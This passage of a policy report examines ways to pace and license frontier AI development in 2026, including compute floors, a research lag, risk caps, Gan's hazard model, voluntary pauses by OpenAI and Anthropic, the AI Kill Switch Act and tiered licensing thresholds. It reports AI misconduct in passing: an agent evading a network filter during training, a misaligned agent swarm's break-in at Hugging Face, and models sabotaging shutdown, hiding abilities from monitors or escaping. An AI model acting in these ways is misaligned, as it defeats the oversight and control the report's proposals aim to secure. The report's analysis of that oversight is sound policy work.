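AI Futures Project proposes four rules for pacing American companies, meaning controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive. It would begin with a temporary full stop, then move to either compute floors or a research lag, and introduce a cap on risk once there were people competent to run it.

| Rule | Example figure | What it fixes | What it lets vary |
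|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop on capability work | All compute serves outside customers | How capable the best models are | How much compute and data companies build up for the restart |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | The share left for capability research, at most 5 percent | How much progress companies make with that share, and how risky it is |
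| Research lag | Models must be nine months old before they help with AI research | The age of the research tools | The size of the slowdown |
| Risk cap | About 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk, as outside assessors judge it | The pace of development and the length of any delay |

The group thinks the government could impose the full stop today with little preparation. A company that uses all its compute to serve customers has none left for training. But it could still stockpile training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

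The compute floors would greatly change a frontier company's budget. Gan notes that in one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. Under the 70 percent floor, such a company would have to nearly reverse those proportions.

A company under that much pressure will try to move its research into whatever the rule exempts, perhaps by labeling capability work as safety research. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from the 25 percent. A company that cheated would then pay for the compute but share the benefit with every competitor. A company could also ask a customer to generate training data and sell it back, so companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Outside auditors with extensive access would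 check compliance, with help from whistleblowers.

Under the publication rule, researchers won't put a company's best secret methods into code that competitors will read, so their findings may not apply to its real models. The group would start with a floor of about 5 percent for safety and raise it if the arrangement worked. Even then, it expects some leakage. In its projection, the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the amount the rule appears to allow.

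Sceptics of fast progress might accept the nine-month lag, since a formula in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, implies that it slows research less when the frontier moves slowly. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that a model at the top makes research ten times as fast as a model at the bottom. If the frontier has moved by 0.1 in the past nine months, researchers who have to use the older model work at 10^−0.1, or 79 percent, of the speed they could reach with the newest one. If it has moved by 0.5, they work at 10^−0.5, or 32 percent. The public would also get new models before companies could use them for internal research, which would give outsiders some warning. The lag would also delay by nine months any attempt by a model to sabotage the design of its successor.

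For the risk cap, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to catastrophe, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The 1 percent figure comes from an example in which racing at full speed for 18 months carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover and regulation cuts this to about 40 percent. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40 percent comes to just under 1 percent per company per month. If regulation also stretched the period by a year, the same total would allow only about 0.6 percent. The group itself calls this limit enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

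The cap's advantage is that it rewards whatever lowers the risk, including safer but slower methods, and lets a company speed up when it can show that this is safe. But it depends entirely on the assessors. If they disagreed as much as the worried and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, their average would depend mostly on how each assessor was weighted, so the parties would fight over who was appointed. The AI Futures Project also concedes that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute floor that applies equally to every company.

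The group is confident that strict pacing should begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict pacing now, but all would begin with moderate trials.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A regulator would like to promise both low risk and a short delay, so that rivals don't catch up. Gan shows that it may be impossible to keep both promises, depending on how productive safety research is.

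In his model, a laboratory divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that beats the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 45 percent of compute for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe per month, or hazard, is

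hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger per step forward × pace) × e^(−S)

Running a model adds danger every month it operates. Each step up to a stronger model adds a separate danger, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties, and the total danger from these steps is the same at any speed. A slower laboratory therefore adds months of running danger without reducing the danger from the steps, unless its safety researchers use the time to raise S.

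Gan's regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. In his scenario, just running the final model without any safety knowledge would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes catastrophe nearly certain within two months. The cap for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, so safety knowledge has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57. That takes about 17 months if all compute goes to safety research, and the deadline allows 30 (the original 18 plus 12). If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory needs about 34 months, and no schedule can keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57 percent of the assumed productivity.

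He then looks for a schedule that does keep them. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much and can repeat its original full-speed development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. This schedule works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. At exactly 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

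That average includes an initial 30 months in which customers get no service at all, which few companies could survive. If the regulator can count on the full assumed productivity, another version stops capability work for 7.5 months and reduces the loss to 4.1 percent over five years. It leaves an 8 percent risk, and customers still lose about half the value of the first two years.

The inputs are judgments. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent, the 40 percent, the three companies and the year of lead from the AI Futures Project's example. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so he calculated that each month would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard for a 12-month pause to bring 75 percent down to 40. Other forecasters put the full-speed risk far below 75 percent. When Gan reran the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent and lowered the ceiling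 in proportion, the break-even points stayed the same, so they don't depend on a high estimate of the danger.

In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory then moves through the dangerous later levels faster and spends less time running models at each of them. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The result for the early pause partly answers the objection that compute left over during a pause will produce a sudden jump afterwards, but it assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If speed is more dangerous than that, the jump could increase the risk, and the objection stands. The AI Futures Project takes the problem seriously for international agreements, which could leave a lot of compute idle for years. Its domestic full stop avoids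 idle chips by using them to serve customers.

A badly used pause can increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors that delay development by a year raise the risk by 5.4 points in the scenario, and a 21-month research lag raises it by 16.8 points. These rules fix the dates, so the risk varies with how productive the research is. Under a ceiling on risk, the delay varies instead, growing in the scenario from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive as expected.

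The companion paper offers an option for people who will reject any delay because of China. Gan finds that a laboratory could take the extra safety compute from what it uses to serve customers and leave capability research alone. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The risk would fall from 75 to 51 percent, which is still dreadful, but no capability would arrive late, so the rule would concede nothing to a rival.

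### The pacing letter and Amodei's speed limit

Around the end of July 2026, employees of the American frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the time Fist and Khan discussed it in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, more than 1,300 had signed and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic had posted messages in support. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown, so someone who opposes a pause today could consistently sign. Fist and Khan similarly think the government should prepare now, with measures that would have few downsides if the danger proved to be exaggerated.

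Amodei went further in his September essay and said that companies must slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet. His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work alongside employees as some bank supervisors do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express'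 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Agreeing was fairly easy at that point because Amodei had suggested a speed limit on self-improvement as a subject for global talks, and his rivals were endorsing only a general direction.

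In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. The speed limit he proposed on November 30 would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic itself is adopting a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

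The wait is a short version of the AI Futures Project's lag. If a company must wait 90 days before using each model to help build the next, it can complete at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year. A 60-day wait allows six, Anthropic's 14 days allow 26, and a nine-month lag allows only one full round. Companies don't yet come near 26 rounds a year, so for now the 14-day rule delays Anthropic by little more than two weeks per model. It would become a serious constraint if models began to produce successors within weeks, which Amodei wants to prevent. None of these limits stops progress, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

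Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Representative Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of much of the plan but doubts that anyone could enforce it. He points out that companies already test their models, and that evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Cotra asked Narayanan a similar conditional question. Amodei's answer would show whether China is his real objection. Mowshowitz suspects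 it isn't, and that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if everyone joined.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) twice after the break-in at Hugging Face. In August it stopped this training for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Work on the product continued, and on September 3 OpenAI began to roll out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

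The second pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

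Anthropic has also paused or delayed some of its work. At the end of August it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. In October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The Straits Times reports that by November 30 Anthropic had put off the full internal use of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

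Anthropic says it used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If that is right, even six weeks can accomplish something, though security is only part of the problem. The company's shares, which had started trading that month, were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't panic, though one morning of trading is little evidence.

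In each case the company chose what to stop and kept the decision to restart for itself. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its own progress by January. METR can see more than the public can, but it doesn't decide when work restarts. A voluntary pause also lasts only as long as the company wants, and Anthropic had already withdrawn an earlier pledge to pause, in February 2026.

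### The slowdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government decide when a company must stop, but only in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A company would have to be able to slow or shut down its systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do so after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

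The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The secretary could act if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its abilities from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The secretary could also act if unintended behaviour caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, a much lower threshold than New York's 50 casualties or $1 billion.

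An order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The secretary might first tell the company to restrict access, disable one capability or give the system less computing power, and suspend the system only if that failed. The pause would be partial because it would apply only to running one system, and the company could go on training others. Officials could check compliance through audits and on-site inspections, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

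The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident. The Hugging Face attack took about three days, so a slowdown order could easily have arrived after the attack was over.

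Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use the power fast enough. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that they were more likely to misuse it, and that companies might meet the official standard and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is a good argument against the secretary's orders but a weaker one against the duty to keep a working off switch, because a company can use its own switch without waiting for an order.

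Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends on January 3. At the end of November, it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. But he will enter the new Congress as the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, with a say in what comes to a vote.

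## Designing a tiered licence

Unlike an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, a licence comes before a company trains or releases a model. Few legislators want to make every developer wait for one, so they usually keep the heaviest duties for the largest models or companies. They then have to decide how heavy those duties should be, and whether any developer in the top tier needs permission to train or release a model.

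### From registration to approval

The table lists duties from weakest to strongest, judged by how much control the developer loses over whether to build or release a model.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What happens if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give the government its name, owners and contacts | Officials know whom to call |
| Published safety plan | Explain how it assesses and reduces risks | Outsiders can criticise the plan |
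| Incident reports | Report serious failures by a deadline | Officials learn about it after something goes wrong |
| Outside audit | Let an outside body check its safety practices | The auditor can object, but the release goes ahead |
| Mandatory testing | Let someone test the model for dangerous abilities | The developer gets a bad result and decides what to do about it |
| Approval before release | Wait for permission to release the model | The model stays in the laboratory, where staff can still use it |
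| Approval before training | Wait for permission to train the model | The company never builds it, if the authority foresees the danger |

A stricter requirement doesn't always make the public safer. An incident report due within 72 hours that leads officials to shut down a system could prevent more harm than a licence from an agency that approves every application.

A duty becomes a licence when an authority can refuse to approve a model because it is too dangerous, even if the developer has filed every document honestly and on time. None of the first five duties gives an authority that power. Under them, a developer could learn from a mandatory test that its model helps amateurs make a pathogen, publish the result and release the model the same day without anyone's permission. It might be breaking its own safety plan, and victims might later sue.

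By this standard, most tiered regulation is not licensing, including the three state laws and the European Union's upper tier. Even New York's abandoned ban on unsafe releases wasn't a licence, because each developer would have judged its own model and the state could only have gone to court afterwards. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills have failed, while more modest ones became law. Even if the strictest tier requires only paperwork, a legislator can truthfully tell voters that it applies to the most powerful models.

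The Sanders–Casar bill is at the other end of the range. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and approval for each model before release. A new cabinet department could order a company to modify a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet, and some reckless violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

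### Hawley and Blumenthal's licence and what became of it

In September 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent oversight body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Under the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023, text in AGORA), licensed companies would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants.

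This would license the company more than the model. A company with an excellent testing programme might keep its licence even after its tests found something alarming, unless "risk management" included a duty to withhold the model. The senators' outline doesn't define the term. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commented that the government would have to define the key elements before it could license anyone.

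Blumenthal called the outline "a milestone" and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Two years later, the two senators introduced a bill that did not require a licence, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

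The bill described in Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) would have the department test a system and give the developer a report on its risks, but the developer could release the system whatever the report's findings. The article incorrectly reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met "the bill's required safety criteria". The bill has no such criteria.

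*Review* (2025), from the industrial security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, pointed out that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight power, but predicted that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties would soon turn into active regulation. That seems plausible, because an official who kept asking for more material could delay a release indefinitely without ever calling the model unsafe. This could be worse for a developer than an explicit licensing system, since the developer would have no standard to meet and no refusal to appeal.

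The bill mostly defers the licensing question. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any certification and licensing requirements that the test results supported. In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the senators pressed for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Marsha Blackburn's separate US Senate draft has sections with the same headings as their programme.

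Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Liability needs no licensing agency or agreed test, and it should make companies more careful. But it is weak against the largest harms, because a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, even if it causes a hundred times that much damage.

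### Who has to prove what

Suppose testers examine ten models and conclude that two are safe and one is dangerous, but can't tell about the other seven. Only the two safe models go on sale if the developer has to prove safety, but nine do if the government has to prove danger. The burden of proof decides every uncertain case, and there may be a lot of them with frontier models.

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published in Ya Libnan, describes a middle course that Senate negotiators were discussing in September 2026. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The developer would bear the burden of proof, but only once the secretary had asked. Reuters could not find out what "reasonable" would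 mean.

A legislature can define the standard as a maximum probability of disaster, a list of abilities that a model must not have, or a level of care. It can also require that a new model be no more than slightly riskier than the models already on sale. That is probably the easiest standard to apply, because testers can run the new and existing models through the same tests. But if each of ten successive models is 10 percent riskier than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the model that preceded the first.

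The law also needs a deadline for the authority's decision and a rule for what happens if the authority misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed authority will approve models it has never examined, and a developer gains by sending it 10,000 pages in the last week. Treating a missed deadline as refusal lets the same authority halt the industry by falling behind, and lets a hostile government block a company without giving a reason. The rule can differ by tier. For example, a model in a middle tier could go on sale if the authority had not decided within 30 days, while one in the top tier could go only to a small group of customers until the authority decided.

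A refused developer needs somewhere to appeal, and both sides will care what happens to the model during the appeal. The Senate negotiators discussed letting companies challenge a block in federal court. Keeping the block in force during the case would leave the developer waiting on a slow court, but if officials have to win in court before they can block anything, the public bears the risk until they do.

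### A government agency or authorised evaluators

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* leaves open whether a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects should do the testing.

An agency has no clients to lose, and it can use secret information. This matters when the test is whether a model can help design a weapon, and the Hawley–Blumenthal programme would offer classified testing for this sort of reason. But an agency's budget and leadership depend on politicians, and it has to compete with AI companies for staff. Private evaluators can probably hire faster and try out different methods, but the developer usually pays them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators who need no licence would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (reported in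 Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The government can reduce this problem by assigning evaluators at random. If one evaluator in five is lax and companies choose for themselves, every company can hire the lax one. With random assignment, each company has a 20 percent chance of getting it, and being lax no longer brings in business. A common industry fund could pay the fees, so that no evaluator depends on any one company.

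Authorised evaluators can also have more or less power. OpenAI has proposed an evaluator that could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private evaluators, but the commerce secretary would keep the power to suspend a company's work (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). This division seems sensible while the government is short of testers. The government can use outside expertise, but an official remains responsible for the decision and a court can review it.

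### Anthropic's proposal and the comparison with aviation

In an essay published in June 2026, Amodei argues that transparency rules are no longer enough. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. Mythos's ability to find software vulnerabilities changed his mind. He now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He thinks developers should have to submit their models to testing, and the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail. He adds that stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

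Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) turns this into a legislative proposal. It covers developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development costs exceed $1 billion. Its four risk areas are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

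Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a report on their overall risks at least every six months, and a description of each significantly more capable model they release. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents. Under Anthropic's definition, a loss of control would count as a serious incident only if it caused death or injury, whereas *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes any loss of control. A company using Anthropic's definition might not have to report an escape that hurt nobody, unless the model had also deceived its developer or met another criterion.

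A government agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required documents, used an unqualified evaluator or one with a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

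Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to ask a court to impose any penalty, with a temporary order available in an emergency. It might also have to rely on the listed violations rather than its own view of the risk. Legislators could combine these options.

The comparison with aviation makes the proposal sound stricter than it is. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the regulator has certified the design. Under Anthropic's framework, a company with complete paperwork can release a model without waiting for approval. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be almost six months old, so a company could start selling a new model between reviews. This combination of mandatory testing and a power to stop a release is close to a licence, and legislators could make it one by requiring a favourable review before each release.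 If they forbade the agency to act on its own assessment, one lenient evaluator could leave it unable to stop a release even when its own experts saw the danger.

In October Politico published an even narrower draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape, so automated research was no longer a ground for blocking. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators would register with the department, but critics objected that evaluators could certify themselves, according to Stanciuc.

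Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The word "imminent" could cause particular trouble, because an evaluator who finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen can't say when anyone will use that ability. A strict judge might agree that the risk was enormous and still refuse to block the model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, but that doesn't affect this problem.

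### Four companies and two tests

Suppose a law puts its strictest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and also earn more than $500 million a year. Four hypothetical companies illustrate which developers would escape those duties.

| Company | Training compute | Annual revenue | Result | Risk left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 4 × 10^26 | $10 billion | Covered | None because of the thresholds |
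| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $30 million | Not covered | Misuse of the model, or theft of its weights |
| Firm that adapts an open model | 2 × 10^26 by the original developer, plus 10^23 of its own | $900 million | Depends on whose compute counts | Misuse after the firm weakens the safeguards |
| Laboratory that keeps its best model in-house | 5 × 10^26 | $2 billion from older models | Covered, but duties tied to release never begin | Loss of control, theft, and automated AI research |

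The start-up's model could be as dangerous as the large laboratory's, because its abilities don't depend on the company's revenue. The start-up may also have fewer people guarding the weights. Legislators could cover developers that meet either test instead of both, but that would include a company that earns $600 million from a small customer-service model. Anthropic's alternative test, $1 billion a year in research and development, would cover some of these start-ups, but not one that spent $900 million. The simplest answer is to drop the revenue test, which protects few small businesses because hardly any can afford 10^26 operations.

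The firm that adapts an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, did only about a two-thousandth of the training itself. If the law counted only that part, the firm would be far below the threshold. New York adds the original training to later fine-tuning, which would put the firm above it. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a large enough system, without defining "substantially". The risk is that the firm may have removed safeguards that were on when the original developer tested the model. But a firm that only taught the model to answer customers in Welsh would face the same duties. A better rule might require new tests only if a modification weakens the safeguards or adds dangerous abilities. Anthropic proposes a similar rule for developers' own models, requiring a new public report whenever a company releases one with materially weaker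 safeguards.

A tiered licence is hardest to apply to a laboratory that keeps its best model in-house. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban on untested releases would never apply to such a model, although the laboratory might still have to take part in the testing programme. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the system itself, and a model without customers earns none. Anthropic's risk reports would include internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, but six months is a long time if the model is helping to build its successor. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan's planned changes to the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

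Requiring approval before training would cover this laboratory early enough. But the authority would have to predict the model's abilities from a training plan, and could easily overestimate or underestimate them. It might do better to require approval before a company first uses a finished model for AI research, when testers could examine the model itself.

### Objections and replies

Critics of licensing often argue that it protects large companies from competition. If compliance cost $20 million a year, the large laboratory in the example would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on it, and the start-up would spend two thirds. Exempting the start-up solves that problem but brings back the gap in coverage. Paying for the start-up's tests from a common fund would be better. Fines can also depend on company size. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million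 a year, which is more than twelve times the start-up's revenue but under 4 percent of the large laboratory's. Anthropic would scale penalties with global revenue. Neither a common fund nor scaled fines would remove the harm from delay, which is much greater for a company with only one product.

The companies may also end up controlling their regulator, which economists call regulatory capture. Hawley is worried about this. "No to them writing the regulations", he said of AI companies at a hearing on September 30, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Anthropic's draft gives him some reason to worry, since its conditions for blocking a model became narrower between June and October. The company may have been trying to win votes or to protect itself, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Hawley's 2023 framework with Blumenthal would have imposed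 strict conflict-of-interest rules on the regulator's staff, and Anthropic suggests waiting periods before evaluators can take certain jobs. Publishing the reviews would also help, because outsiders could see which evaluators never object. Capture is a risk with weaker rules too, since a company with enough influence to capture a licensing agency could probably get an ineffective transparency law instead.

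Opponents of licensing also fear that a government would refuse licences to companies it dislikes. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government then used export controls to force the company to suspend access to two models from June 12 until it lifted the restrictions on June 30. The government cited a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in one of them, Fable 5. That is a legitimate safety concern, and the sequence of events doesn't prove a political motive, but the government was able to take a model offline without a licensing law.

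A licensing law could therefore protect developers if it listed the grounds for refusal, required equal treatment and let courts make the final decision. Anthropic's October draft would also forbid every agency other than the Commerce Department to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. But if the Commerce Department were slow or wrong, no other agency could step in.

The shortage of experts is harder to address. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's proposal depends on "has yet to be built". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up its programme and no new money. An agency with five teams, each taking two months per review, could complete 30 reviews a year. If ten companies each submitted four models a year,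 the backlog would grow by ten every year, and what happened to those models would depend on the rule for when the agency doesn't respond in time. The agency could keep up if it reviewed only the models with significantly greater abilities, which is a good reason to keep the top tier small.

Finally, nobody agrees on how safe a model has to be. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Anthropic and the government then began working on a common technical framework for judging jailbreaks. Some supporters of licensing would reply that a regulator can set a provisional standard and improve it with experience. Others would test models for a year or so before setting a pass mark, roughly as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides. Testing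 first should produce a better standard, but until Congress adopted one, a developer could still release a model that had done badly in every test.

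## Setting thresholds and the dates when duties begin

Legislators who disagree about how safe a model has to be can still agree on which developers should have extra duties. They usually set a threshold, a measurable line above which those duties begin. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, for example, face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that thresholds are imperfect, because most risks increase gradually and legislators have to choose something they can measure, which may not be what worries them.

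| Threshold | What it measures | When it can be known | How a developer could evade it | Why opposed parties might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Before training, from the plan | Get the same abilities with less training, or leave some operations out of the count | Developers can plan for it, and advocates can act before the model exists |
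| Measured capability | Results on tests of hacking or biology, for example | During or after training | Test late, test badly or don't test | Sceptics expect models to stay below the line, and advocates expect them to cross it |
| Revenue or research spending | The size of the company's business or AI budget | Every year, from the accounts | Split the company or relabel the spending | Small firms are exempt, and officials can watch the largest developers closely |
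| Number of users | How many people or businesses use a model | After release | Sell through other companies, or keep the model in-house | Developers owe nothing until a product succeeds, and advocates get rules for the most widely used products |

A law can't require a developer to handle training data carefully if the developer learns only after release that the law covers its model. A compute threshold avoids this problem because developers can estimate compute in advance. The European Union can therefore require them to notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting a model to exceed 10^25 operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

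Someone other than the developer must also be able to check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many did nothing.

The California report recommends matching the threshold to the purpose of the law. Legislators who want to protect start-ups would use company size, those worried about misuse would use test results, and those worried about widespread disruption would use the number of users. This advice suits a legislature with one purpose, but the parties to a compromise usually have several.

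A threshold based on the number of users works poorly for catastrophic risk. The European Union's law on online platforms places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, which makes sense if harm grows with the audience. But a model that a laboratory uses only to automate its own research may have a few hundred users, and a single terrorist could cause a catastrophe with a model that helps make a pathogen. The developer of an open model may also not know how many people use it.

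### Counting training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

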